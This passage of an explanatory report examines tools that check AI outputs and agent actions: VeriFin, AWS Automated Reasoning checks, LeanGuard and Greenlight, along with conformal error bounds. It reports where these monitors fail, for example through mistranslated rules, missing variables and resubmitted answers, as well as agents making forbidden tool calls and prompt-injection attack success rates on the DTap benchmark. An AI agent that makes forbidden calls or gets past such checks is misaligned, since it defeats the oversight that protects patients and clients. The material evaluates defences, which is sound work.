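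When the right holding was missing, six generative models still chose a wrong one in 38% to 86% of items. Most of these models were inexpensive and all ran at low reasoning settings, so the strongest models may do better. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev, the most cautious, chose a wrong holding in 30% of items where the right one was missing, but it also answered "none" in 26% of items where the right one was present, compared with fewer than 8% for every generative model.

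Generative and decision models complement each other. When Demir accepted the best generative model's answer only if a decision model agreed, and sent the other answers to a person for review, the generative model's wrong citations fell by half. This is often worthwhile for a law firm, since an unnecessary review requires a lookup, while a wrong citation may end up in a filing.

### Medical questions

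Retrieval usually improves medical answers, but not by much. *RAG-X* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found an odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval. At that ratio, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly without retrieval would answer about 67% correctly with it, and a model that starts at 90% would rise only to about 92%.

The search is often the weak point. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026) cites earlier work in which the relevance of retrieved passages was as low as 22% on medical benchmarks. Its own method changes the query to avoid passages that look similar but are likely to mislead. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) got the best results by rewriting the query, searching by embedding and then reranking. In *MRAG*, Li and Zhu (2026) tested tasks in English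 and Chinese and found that retrieval helped, but how much depended on the search method, model size and prompt. A clinic therefore can't assume that a published gain will carry over to its own documents.

An exam score is also weak evidence that a model cites correctly, because the model can choose the right option from what it learned in training and cite an irrelevant page. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a pilot study on biomedical documents, distinguishes internal grounding accuracy from strict citation accuracy. An answer may follow from the retrieved passages taken together even if its citations don't show which passage supports which sentence. The study reports reliable answers when the sources contained enough evidence, but leaves sentence-level citations and validation by human experts to future work.

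For a pharmacist, the second measure matters more. If the assistant lists five documents under a paragraph about doses, she has to read all five to check one number. A clinic comparing products should ask what share of individual sentences clinicians judged to be supported by their own citations.

### Automatic groundedness checkers

Because people can't read every source, vendors also sell learned validators that estimate whether an answer follows from its passages. They test what computer scientists call grounding. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) describes the target as support from the evidence the system received, "not factuality in the world". An answer can fail by including details that appear nowhere in the passages or by contradicting them. A faithful summary of an out-of-date passage does neither, though it may be wrong.

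Even at this narrower task, the checkers are unreliable on realistic material. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five of them by F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are right and the share of faults that are flagged. A high score requires both shares to be high. On HaluEval, a widely used benchmark, every checker scored above 0.8 and one reached 0.996. On naturally occurring errors from retrieval systems, all five scored below 0.7. Scores also fell by 0.09 to 0.23 when the source text was longer than 5,000 characters, or two to three pages. A vendor's HaluEval score is therefore poor evidence of how well a checker will work on long contracts or clinical guidelines.

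A checker that can search for sources itself does not solve the problem either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent with search, caught 84.4% of the errors, with an F1 score of 55.0%. Those figures imply a precision of about 41%, so roughly six in ten of its flags were false alarms. It took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, and subtle errors remained difficult for all five models tested. Newer models will probably do better, but a firm should measure false alarms as well as catches, because a lawyer who sees mostly false alarms may stop reading the flags.

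### VeriFin: checking a figure against a tagged filing

The strongest results come from a setting where the source is already structured. US companies file their accounts with electronic tags in a format called XBRL. Each tag records what a figure measures, the period it covers and its unit. The filing also specifies how some figures add up to others. VeriFin uses this information to check a number in a language model's answer to a question about a filing.

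For example, someone might ask VeriFin for Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year. A language model proposes a plan with the figures needed, the period and the formula. Ordinary software then finds the tagged facts for research and development ($34,550 million) and for selling and administration ($27,601 million). If the filing has no fact for the right period and unit, VeriFin abstains.

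The formula must come from a source other than the answer under test. VeriFin accepts one that the question states, one that the filing declares, one from a curated list of financial definitions, or one that the filing's text defines. If none of these provides a complete and unambiguous formula, it abstains. Here the formula is a simple sum, so the expected value *v* is 62,151. A solver then checks whether the model's answer *a* satisfies

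|*v* − *a*| ≤ τ,

where τ is half of the last unit reported, or $0.5 million in this case. If the model had mistakenly given the total for 2024, which was $57,467 million, VeriFin would reject it.

Hall and colleagues tested answers from six models on three sets of questions. They built the largest, XBRLFiling, with 600 questions from the filings of 28 companies, and took 67 and 403 numerical questions from two existing benchmarks, FinanceBench and TAT-DQA. In all 18 combinations of model and question set, VeriFin gave no false approvals among the answers the researchers could grade. A language model acting as judge gave as many as 456 false approvals in a single combination, where Llama-3.1-8B had answered most of the 600 questions wrongly.

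The results for GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six models, show the cost of this caution.

| Benchmark | False approvals by the judge | False approvals by VeriFin | Correct answers VeriFin approved | Correct answers VeriFin rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600) | 1 | 0 | 560 | 37 | 0 |
| FinanceBench (67) | 9 | 0 | 34 | 6 | 20 |
| TAT-DQA (403) | 31 | 0 | 282 | 28 | 80 |

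On XBRLFiling, VeriFin's recall was 560 out of 597, or 94%. On FinanceBench, it gave no verdict on 30% of the questions. When a weaker model wrote the answers, VeriFin could be both safer and less strict than the judge. On XBRLFiling, it approved 304 of Qwen3-30B's correct answers and none of its wrong ones, while the judge approved 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones.

Some of the zeros are stronger evidence than others. GPT-5.5 gave only three wrong answers on XBRLFiling, so VeriFin had only three chances to approve one. Llama-3.1-8B's answers were a much harder test, because VeriFin rejected about 460 wrong answers on XBRLFiling without approving any wrong ones. On FinanceBench, VeriFin approved only ten of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, too few to rule out a substantial error rate among approvals.

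The benchmarks also favour VeriFin. Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling from the same declared sums that VeriFin uses to find its formulas, and 19 of the 59 metrics VeriFin defines are specific to FinanceBench. They left out questions that need qualitative judgement. VeriFin also receives the right filing in advance, so these tests do not cover the risk of retrieving the wrong company's accounts or a superseded version.

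The solver's verdict is certain only for the facts and formula it receives, and a language model still helps to choose them. VeriFin rejected one correct answer for 2025 because it checked it against the figures for 2026. In another case, it confused the net value of a company's property and equipment with the gross value. Both mistakes blocked correct answers, but the same kind of mistake could lead to a false approval. For example, if the planning model and the answering model both misread "last year" as 2024, the facts, calculation and answer would all agree, and the solver could approve an answer for the wrong year.

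The clinic can copy this design for questions about doses. The assistant could still explain the guideline in its own words, but a program would check the number in the answer against the limit in the coded dose rule rather than against a passage from the guideline. If the record contains no recent kidney test, the program should abstain.

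## Testing answers and actions against a formal rule base

VeriFin checks one figure against one formula, but an answer about a refund, a benefit or a dose often depends on several rules and on facts the question may leave out. A symbolic rule layer can check such answers because a solver can work out what follows from all the rules together.

### How a solver reaches a verdict

Let *M* be the rules, *P* the facts stated in the question or answer (the premises) and *C* the claim. The claim follows from the rules if it is true in every situation that fits both *M* and *P*. To check this without going through the situations one by one, the solver searches for a counterexample, values that make *M* and *P* true and *C* false. If it proves that none exists, the claim follows. It also searches for values that make *M*, *P* and *C* all true. If there are none, the claim contradicts the rules. If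 both searches find values, the rules neither prove nor contradict the claim.

Suppose a pharmacist asks whether a patient may take 500 mg of the clinic's drug three times a day, and the assistant answers "Yes". The daily total is 1,500 mg, and the limit is 2,000 mg, or 1,000 mg for a patient with reduced kidney function. If the pharmacist says that the patient's kidney function is normal, the answer follows from the rule. If she says that it is reduced, the answer contradicts the rule. If she doesn't mention it, the solver finds one case in which the answer is right and another in which it is wrong. The two cases let her see that she still has to look up the patient's kidney function.

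The method fails if the rules and premises contradict each other. No situation can satisfy them all, so the solver never finds a counter-example and every claim appears to follow, including both "Yes" and "No" to the same question. A checker has to test for contradictions before it tests the claim.

### ARc and the park ticket

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a check of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks, or ARc. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how ARc works and reports its test results. Nearly all of the researchers work at AWS.

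The example is a set of pricing rules for an invented park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the final fee in credits. Credits are worth $1 each, cost $0.60 and come in packs of five. Anyone who uses them gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to the total expense.

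A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough."

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What she spends before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 ($9 on credits and $23.125 in cash) |
| What she spends with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

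Using credits reduces her discount by $5.625 but saves her $6, so she can just afford the ticket. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved the chatbot's answer on the incorrect assumption that the smaller discount must make credits a bad deal. Newer models may not make this mistake.

ARc reported that the rules neither confirmed nor contradicted the chatbot's answer, so it did not approve it. It returned one scenario in which the visitor has no credits and can't enter, and another in which she has 15 and can. To the visitor, the answer is wrong because she can buy credits. ARc did not mark it wrong because the formal rules treat the purchase of credits as an unknown fact rather than as her choice.

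### Two translations and seven verdicts

ARc uses language models at two points. The first is before the service goes live, when a model translates the organisation's policy document into a policy model, which consists of variables, each with an English description, and rules. ARc splits the document into pieces, translates each piece and merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. In a step An and colleagues call vetting, staff can then read the rules in structured English, run test questions and correct mistakes.

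The second translation happens every time ARc checks an answer. Three language models separately turn the question and answer into premises and claims, using the policy model's variables. A solver compares the results, and the confidence of each translation is the share of the three that imply it. Suppose two models translate the chatbot's answer as "entry is not allowed" and the third as "entry is allowed". The first translation gets a confidence of 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default, ARc requires 3/3. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that when confidence is below the threshold, the service reports an ambiguity instead of a verdict that might be wrong. This catches disagreements between the models but not a misreading that all three share.

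| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the rules and premises |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts them |
| Satisfiable | They leave the claim open |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |
| TranslationAmbiguous | The models' translations do not agree enough |
| NoTranslations | The policy's variables cannot express the text |
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long |

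Only a Valid verdict counts as approval. For Valid, Invalid and Impossible verdicts, ARc also returns the rules it used, so another program can repeat the proof.

### What "99% soundness" measures

An and colleagues report that ARc exceeds 99% soundness. They define soundness as a rate, 1 minus the share of all decisions that are false approvals, which differs from soundness in the strict sense.

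The test used questions about policy documents from the ConditionalQA benchmark. The researchers kept the correct answers and made faulty ones by removing a necessary condition, reversing a claim or merging conditions that contradict each other. They also included 14 questions that the documents can't answer. This gave 377 correct items and 186 others. ARc judged each item three times, using policy models that nobody had vetted.

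| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

ARc wrongly approved ten answers. That is 0.6% of its 1,689 decisions, which gives the 99.4% soundness, but it is 5.6% of its 179 approvals, so about one approved answer in 18 was wrong. ARc approved about one correct answer in seven (14.9% recall), and its accuracy was 42.4%.

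A guard that rejected everything would score 100% on this measure of soundness. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall. Accuracy is also flawed here, because two-thirds of the answers were correct and a guard that approved everything would have been 67% accurate.

Soundness in this sense also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If it is wrong 1% of the time, showing customers every answer with no guard gives 99% soundness. An and colleagues prefer this measure because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval. A patient or policyholder who has just read an approved answer instead needs to know what share of approved answers are wrong.

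With a better chatbot, a smaller share of ARc's approvals would be wrong. Suppose 5% of 10,000 answers are wrong and ARc's approval rates for correct and wrong answers stay the same. It would approve about 1,419 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, so 0.6% of its approvals would be wrong. It would also hold back more than 8,000 correct answers.

The researchers gave the same items to other methods, some of which involve no formal logic.

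| Method | Correct approvals | False approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Language model as judge, three votes must agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 32.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other sampled answers | 976 | 118 | 10.8% | 86.3% |
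| LINC, another system based on logic | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 6.6% |

With a single translation, ARc did slightly worse than the judge in the last two columns. The solver's reasoning was exact, but it can still reach a wrong verdict when the rules or claims it receives are mistranslated. Requiring three translations to agree cut the false approvals from 27 to 10 but also removed almost half of ARc's correct approvals. LINC had the lowest share of wrong approvals, but it could not produce a formal translation in 696 of the 1,689 cases.

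In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". It repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) and recommended the service to finance, healthcare and legal services. In the benchmark, the service recognised 15 of every 100 correct answers, where most buyers would expect 99 from AWS's claim. The "up to 99%" may come from another test, but neither announcement describes one, and the only figure near 99% in the benchmark is soundness.

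### Whether a rejection is a failure

An and colleagues reply that a rejected answer is a deferral, because the system either sends it back to the model with ARc's feedback or passes the question to a person. The customer never sees the rejected answer. They tested sending answers back to the model on customer-facing policies from six businesses, after people had vetted the policy models. A language model revised each answer that ARc had not approved, and the share of approved answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, where the model can see from the two scenarios which condition it left out.

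ARc itself checked the revised answers, so the 46% is the share it approved, which may differ from the share that is correct. The gain was much smaller on the benchmark with unvetted policies, where approvals rose from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten.

A fallible filter may eventually approve a bad answer if the answer can be revised and resubmitted. ARc made this mistake less often than the other methods. After up to ten revisions, it had approved an answer to one of the 14 unanswerable questions, while the judge with three votes had approved answers to nine and three other methods had approved answers to all 14.

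Within five rounds of revision, 83% of Invalid answers and 69% of Satisfiable ones became Valid, compared with 25% of ambiguous ones and none of the Impossible ones. When a translation is ambiguous or missing, An and colleagues found it more effective to change the policy model, which may lack a variable or have two that overlap. The clinic could therefore send Invalid and Satisfiable answers back to the assistant and give the other verdicts to whoever maintains its rules as a list of repairs.

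Even in the better of the two tests, people would have to handle more than half of the answers, and each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, cites ARc's 99% soundness but not its recall. He does discuss the cases that fail automatic verification, and he expects software developers who are used to accepting every suggestion to approve them without proper thought. A pharmacist whose queue is mostly correct answers could fall into the same habit.

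### What vetting changed in an airline's policy

An and colleagues used Ryanair's refund policy to measure what human correction adds. They collected 62 statements and answers, some taken from the policy and others written by a language model or by three people, and labelled each by hand. They used these to test the policy model as ARc first produced it, and again after people had worked on it for several hours.

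| | Correct answers approved (of 44) | Other answers approved (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Before vetting | 11 (25%) | 2 (11%) |
| After vetting | 20 (45%) | 0 |

(The paper prints a false-positive rate of 8.7% for the first row, but 2 of 18 is 11%.)

Vetting clearly helped, although ARc still refused more than half of the correct answers. The result of zero wrong approvals is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about a third of the tests were held out and the rest could have guided the corrections. Also, a guard that wrongly approves 10% of bad answers would still have a 15% chance of approving none out of 18.

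One of the errors shows how a verdict can help a person find a missing exception. Early in the document, Ryanair states that passengers get no refund if the flight operated and they didn't travel. A later section lists exceptions, such as a passenger whom the airline refused to board. ARc translated both passages into rules but didn't connect the exceptions to the earlier rule. For a passenger who was refused boarding on a flight that operated, one rule allowed a refund and the other prohibited it. ARc marked the correct answer as Impossible and returned the two rules, so a person could add the exception.

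Other problems were in Ryanair's own wording. The policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can still claim, and no solver can resolve that ambiguity.

### What a Valid verdict covers

AWS's technical reference for programmers, *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningValidFinding*, defines a Valid finding as one whose claims are "definitively true and logically implied by the premises". But AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, says a Valid result covers only the parts of the text that the policy's variables capture. In the guide's example, if a policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the checks may return Valid for the sentence "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note."

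The clinic's policy model could have the same gap. Suppose it has variables for dose and kidney function but not for pregnancy. ARc could then return Valid for the answer "Yes, she can take 500 mg twice a day while pregnant", because it can check only the dose.

A premise can also be false. ARc checks whether the claim follows from the premises, not whether the premises match the patient's record. If the pharmacist's question wrongly states that the patient's kidneys are normal, ARc will label "Yes" to 1,500 mg a day as Valid, even though that dose is dangerous. To catch this error, the clinic's software would have to fetch the kidney result itself and add it to the text that ARc checks.

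AWS reports that PitCrew, a company that sells AI agents, uses ARc to check drafts of Form ADV, which investment advisers file to register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The agent converts the form into claims and tests them against the form's rules. Here too, the check can reveal an inconsistent or incomplete entry, but a false entry that fits the rules would pass.

The user guide lists several other limits. ARc works only in US English, gives no protection against malicious instructions hidden in a text, and may not evaluate a submission if part of it is encoded. A source document can have at most 50,000 characters, though customers can split a longer one. Most importantly, ARc only reports its findings and never blocks an answer, so the developer has to write the code that withholds any answer not rated Valid. If that code treats "NoTranslations" as harmless, answers that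 ARc never checked will reach the patient.

AWS provides tools for finding faults in the policy model. One is a fidelity report, which scores how completely and accurately the rules cover the source document and links each rule to the sentences it is based on. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS introduced automated help with corrections and acknowledged that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

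### Checking a tool call before it runs

Actions are easier to check than answers because nobody has to translate them. A tool call already consists of a function's name and a value for each of its fields. AWS has a separate product for checking tool calls, AgentCore Policy. AWS says a gateway between the agent and its tools applies rules written in the policy language Cedar before any tool runs.

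Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (November 2026) proved that the monitor in their research system, *LeanGuard*, applies its rules as written. They wrote both the monitor and the rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about programs.

LeanGuard intercepts each tool call that an agent proposes. An adapter, a program written for the application, reads the facts that the rules need from the organisation's own database. LeanGuard does not accept anything the agent or a tool has written as evidence, so a planted note saying that the customer has already agreed has no effect. It then applies the rules to the call, these facts and a log of earlier events. If LeanGuard allows the call, it records the call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a one-off payment while the result of the first attempt is unknown.

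There are three kinds of rule. A permit marks a type of action as allowed in principle, a requirement adds a condition that must hold, and a forbid blocks an action outright. LeanGuard allows a call if and only if

(at least one permit applies) and (every applicable requirement holds) and (no forbid applies) and (no rule produced an error).

The clinic would write a permit for the prescription function and turn its three renewal rules into requirements. Rules can also refer to the past, with operators for what happened just before, at least once, or continuously since some event. The clinic could use these operators to require that the patient has had a blood test since the last renewal.

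The last condition in the formula matters when data is missing. Suppose the clinic writes its third rule as "it is not the case that a recorded allergy conflicts with the drug", and the allergy record fails to load. Software that treats a missing record as no conflict would count the rule as satisfied and send the prescription. LeanGuard treats missing data as an error, not as a false statement, and denies the call.

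### What LeanGuard proves and what it assumes

Sankar and colleagues defined the rule language in two ways: as a program that evaluates the rules, and as an independent mathematical definition of what each rule means. They proved that the two agree for every policy and every history of events, so any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy under the mathematical definition. Lean checks the proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so they take no time while the agent runs.

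This excludes a class of bugs, such as errors in how the monitor handles "since the last renewal". The guarantee for a live system also depends on several assumptions that nobody has proved.

The adapter must report the facts correctly. If it reads another patient's allergy record, LeanGuard will apply the rules correctly to the wrong record. Every consequential call must also pass through the monitor, and the experiment on agents' routes showed that this is hard to arrange.

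The formal rules must also match the written policy, and the proofs can't show whether a rule has been left out. For their tests, Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft the rules, then corrected them by hand. They ended up with 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean, covering only the parts of the written policies that a check on tool calls can enforce.

Finally, the record of a customer's consent must be genuine. LeanGuard proves that a matching, unused confirmation exists, but not that the customer meant to give it. In the tests, a language model simulated the confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

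### What enforcement cost in the tests

The first test used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks. Without a guard, at least 33 forbidden calls took effect, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard, none did. This was inevitable because the researchers counted violations with the same rules that LeanGuard enforces. The result confirms that the software works as designed, but the findings about violations the rules missed and the rules' drawbacks are more informative.

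To look for what the rules missed, Sankar and colleagues had a language model check each run against the full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without a guard and 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard when the agent received feedback on denied calls. LeanGuard had allowed every call in the flagged runs, so each flag came from either a gap in the formalization or a mistake by the model, and an audit of 88 flagged runs found both.

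LeanGuard's effect on task completion depended on what it returned after blocking a call. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guard and 68.9% when LeanGuard returned only a notice that the call had not gone through. When it also returned the rule they had broken and a hint, they completed 70.9%, a difference from 72.7% that could be due to chance. This feedback also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, because agents repeated the same call less often. Success fell more in the shop tasks, from 73.9% to 66.0% even with feedback.

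Sankar and colleagues also tested two other guards against LeanGuard's rules. Without a guard, a forbidden call took effect in 2.0% of runs. The rate was 1.6% with ToolSafe, which uses a learned model, and 2.6% with Progent, which enforces symbolic limits on tool calls. Neither difference from the unguarded rate is statistically significant. The comparison favours LeanGuard because its rules defined what counted as a violation.

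The second test, DTap, measures prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an agent malicious instructions. Direct attacks put the instructions in the request, and indirect ones hide them in material that the agent reads. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect ones from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the researchers had configured it to let agents read data but not change anything, and the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

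In finance and law, no direct attacks succeeded, but agents also completed no legitimate tasks. In the medical tasks, LeanGuard blocked patient registration, and agents completed 0.3% of the legitimate work. Agents remained useful only in telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require a change. They still completed 75% of those tasks, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. These results are therefore weak evidence of how secure a clinic would be, since it has to let its assistant send prescriptions.

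LeanGuard allowed no changes to the data in the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a request for card details. Direct attacks that aimed to make a medical agent distort a diagnosis, ignore an allergy or cause similar harm succeeded in 21% to 37% of cases, depending on the type. A clinic would need a separate check on the text, because a monitor on the prescription function would not stop the assistant from telling a patient with a penicillin allergy that amoxicillin is safe.

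### Repairing a denied call

Because the policies are Lean programs, Lean can also search for a small change that would make a denied call acceptable, and prove that the policy allows the result. When Sankar and colleagues tried this on recorded denials, Lean found a repair for 88 of the 252 calls that LeanGuard had denied because of a wrong value, and each search typically took two milliseconds. Most repairs redirected a refund to the customer's original payment method. Agents did not receive the repairs during the tests, so the effect on completed tasks is unknown.

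The proof shows that the policy allows the repaired call. A person has to write a separate rule that defines which changes preserve the user's intention. For prescriptions, that rule should probably allow no change to the dose. If the assistant drafts 500 mg five times a day, changing it to four times a day meets the 2,000 mg limit, but no doctor has prescribed that dose either.

### Proofs about the rules themselves

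In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, which also checks tool calls. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Greenlight blocks every tool and network destination that a team hasn't approved. A language model drafts rules from the company's documents and past tool calls, and a solver looks for conflicts between them. Before accepting a rule, the team can see which recorded calls the rule would have blocked. One early user, LoanLogics, wants to check that its mortgage-auditing agents follow the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks.

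CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes the analyst Frank Dickson, who points out that AgentCore Policy already enforced rules outside the agent. Greenlight adds a search, before the rules take effect, for any sequence of tool calls that would break one. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. In a clinic, these might be permission to read patient records and to send email to any address.

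Wheatley (2026), covering the launch in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, describes "unbreakable rules" and a method that AWS says can prove statements with complete certainty. Dickson finds AWS more candid in its technical documentation. The analysis assumes that tools report their actions correctly, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't apply to another spelling, and a check on one gateway doesn't establish that the agent can't reach a different one. Dickson adds that the mathematics can show that the rulebook is consistent, but not that it is correct.

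AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, justified the product by saying that an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). If the mistakes are independent, the figure is 37%. A monitor can improve those odds only when a mistake breaks a rule and the agent then finds a correct way to continue. If the renewal assistant picks the wrong one of two permitted drugs, at a dose within the limit and with no allergy conflict, all three rules hold and the prescription goes to the pharmacy.

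## Estimating how many errors still get through

A wrong prescription that breaks no rule passes every exact check, and learned checks miss errors too. Anyone who relies on a guarded system therefore needs an estimate of how many wrong outputs still get through. The reliability of that estimate depends on how they obtained it.

### What a clean test shows

The simplest method is to give the guard outputs that are known to be wrong and count how many it approves. Suppose it approves none of *n*. Let *p* be the true probability that it approves a wrong output. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* correct rejections in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so the 95% upper limit is

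*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Test in which the guard approved no wrong answers | Wrong answers | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFin on GPT-5.5's answers about company filings | 3 | 63% |
| ARc on Ryanair's refund policy, after vetting | 18 | 15% |
| VeriFin on Llama-3.1-8B's answers about company filings | about 460 | 0.7% |
| A test large enough to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 0.1% |

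A guard that approves about one wrong answer in seven could still have produced ARc's result. If only six of the 18 wrong answers were kept from the people correcting the rules, the upper limit on the share of wrong answers approved would be 39%.

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the test then needs about 4,700 trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

For this rate, only wrong outputs count as trials. If 2% of the assistant's drafts are wrong, the clinic would have to examine about 150,000 drafts to collect 3,000 natural errors. Planting errors takes much less work, but planted errors may be easier for a guard to catch. The clinic could instead measure the share of all drafts that are both wrong and approved. That would need only 3,000 ordinary drafts, though a pharmacist would have to check every approved one. In either case, the trials must be a random sample of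 real use. A hundred rewordings of each of 30 questions are not 3,000 independent trials.

### Setting a threshold with a conformal method

A test of this kind measures a guard that already exists, whereas a conformal method uses labelled examples to set the guard's threshold. With text, developers often use a conformal method to delete doubtful claims from an answer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

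1. Software splits the answer to each calibration question into separate claims and scores each claim for how likely it is to be true.
2. A person or a model labels each claim true or false.
3. For each question, the software finds the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is true.
4. It sorts these thresholds from smallest to largest and chooses the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where *n* is the number of questions and α is the error target.
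5. In use, it deletes every claim that does not score above the chosen threshold.

Suppose the clinic has 99 past questions from pharmacists and an error target of 10%. The answer to one of them contains four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the claim scoring 0.6 is false. The threshold for this question is 0.6, which removes the false claim and the true one below it. The position in step 4 is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the clinic uses the 90th smallest of its 99 thresholds. If that is 0.75, the software will delete every claim scoring 0.75 or less from a new answer.

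The method depends on the cases being exchangeable, meaning that changing their order does not change their joint probability distribution (Vellore and Jha, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*). In the clinic, this means that nothing systematically distinguishes the new question from the 99 old ones. The new question's lowest safe threshold is still unknown, but it is equally likely to hold any rank among all 100 thresholds, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the old ones. In that case, the clinic's threshold removes every false claim.

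The formula is also why Ray's 5% target needed at least 19 violating examples. With only 18 examples, the position is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There is no 19th example, so only a threshold that blocks everything keeps the guarantee.

### An average, and for whom

The method guarantees at least a 90% chance that the filtered answer contains no false claim. This probability covers the random draw of the 99 calibration questions and the new question together. The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable and the labels are correct.

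The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular clinic's error rate can be higher. With 99 calibration questions and no tied scores, about one clinic in 20 would get a threshold whose true error rate is above 15%. A larger calibration set makes this less likely.

The guarantee also averages over patients. Suppose 90% of questions concern patients with normal kidney function, and 5% of the filtered answers about them contain a false claim. The other 10% concern patients with reduced kidney function, and 55% of the filtered answers about them contain one. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, so the clinic meets its target even though more than half of the answers about patients with reduced kidney function contain a false claim.

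Vellore and Jha contrast this average, known as marginal coverage, with a guarantee for each class, which requires calibrating each class on its own examples. The clinic could calibrate separately for kidney patients if it has enough labelled questions about them. It would need at least nine for a 10% target, and many more for a useful threshold. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a method by Cherian and colleagues that extends the guarantee to different subgroups of prompts. Even then, the guarantee holds on average within each subgroup, not for any one patient or client.

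The guarantee also doesn't cover what the filter removes. Suppose an answer gives a drug's general limit of 2,000 mg a day and then the lower limit of 1,000 mg for patients with reduced kidney function. If the second claim has a low score, the filter deletes it and leaves the first. Every remaining claim is true, so the answer counts as a success, but it could lead a pharmacist to approve twice the permitted dose for a patient with reduced kidney function.

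### How much a strict target deletes

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered answers from a system that searches for documents up to three times before it writes. They used two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on three sets of general-knowledge questions. At a 95% target, 96% to 97% of filtered answers had no unsupported claims, compared with 56% to 76% of unfiltered ones. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty, and an empty answer counts as having no unsupported claims.

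The small calibration sets probably made the filter delete more. Each had 30 questions, and at a 95% target the formula gives position 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30. The threshold was therefore the highest of the 30 values, so a single false claim with a high score could determine how much the filter deleted from every answer. The support rates are also less certain because the same model wrote the answers and labelled the claims.

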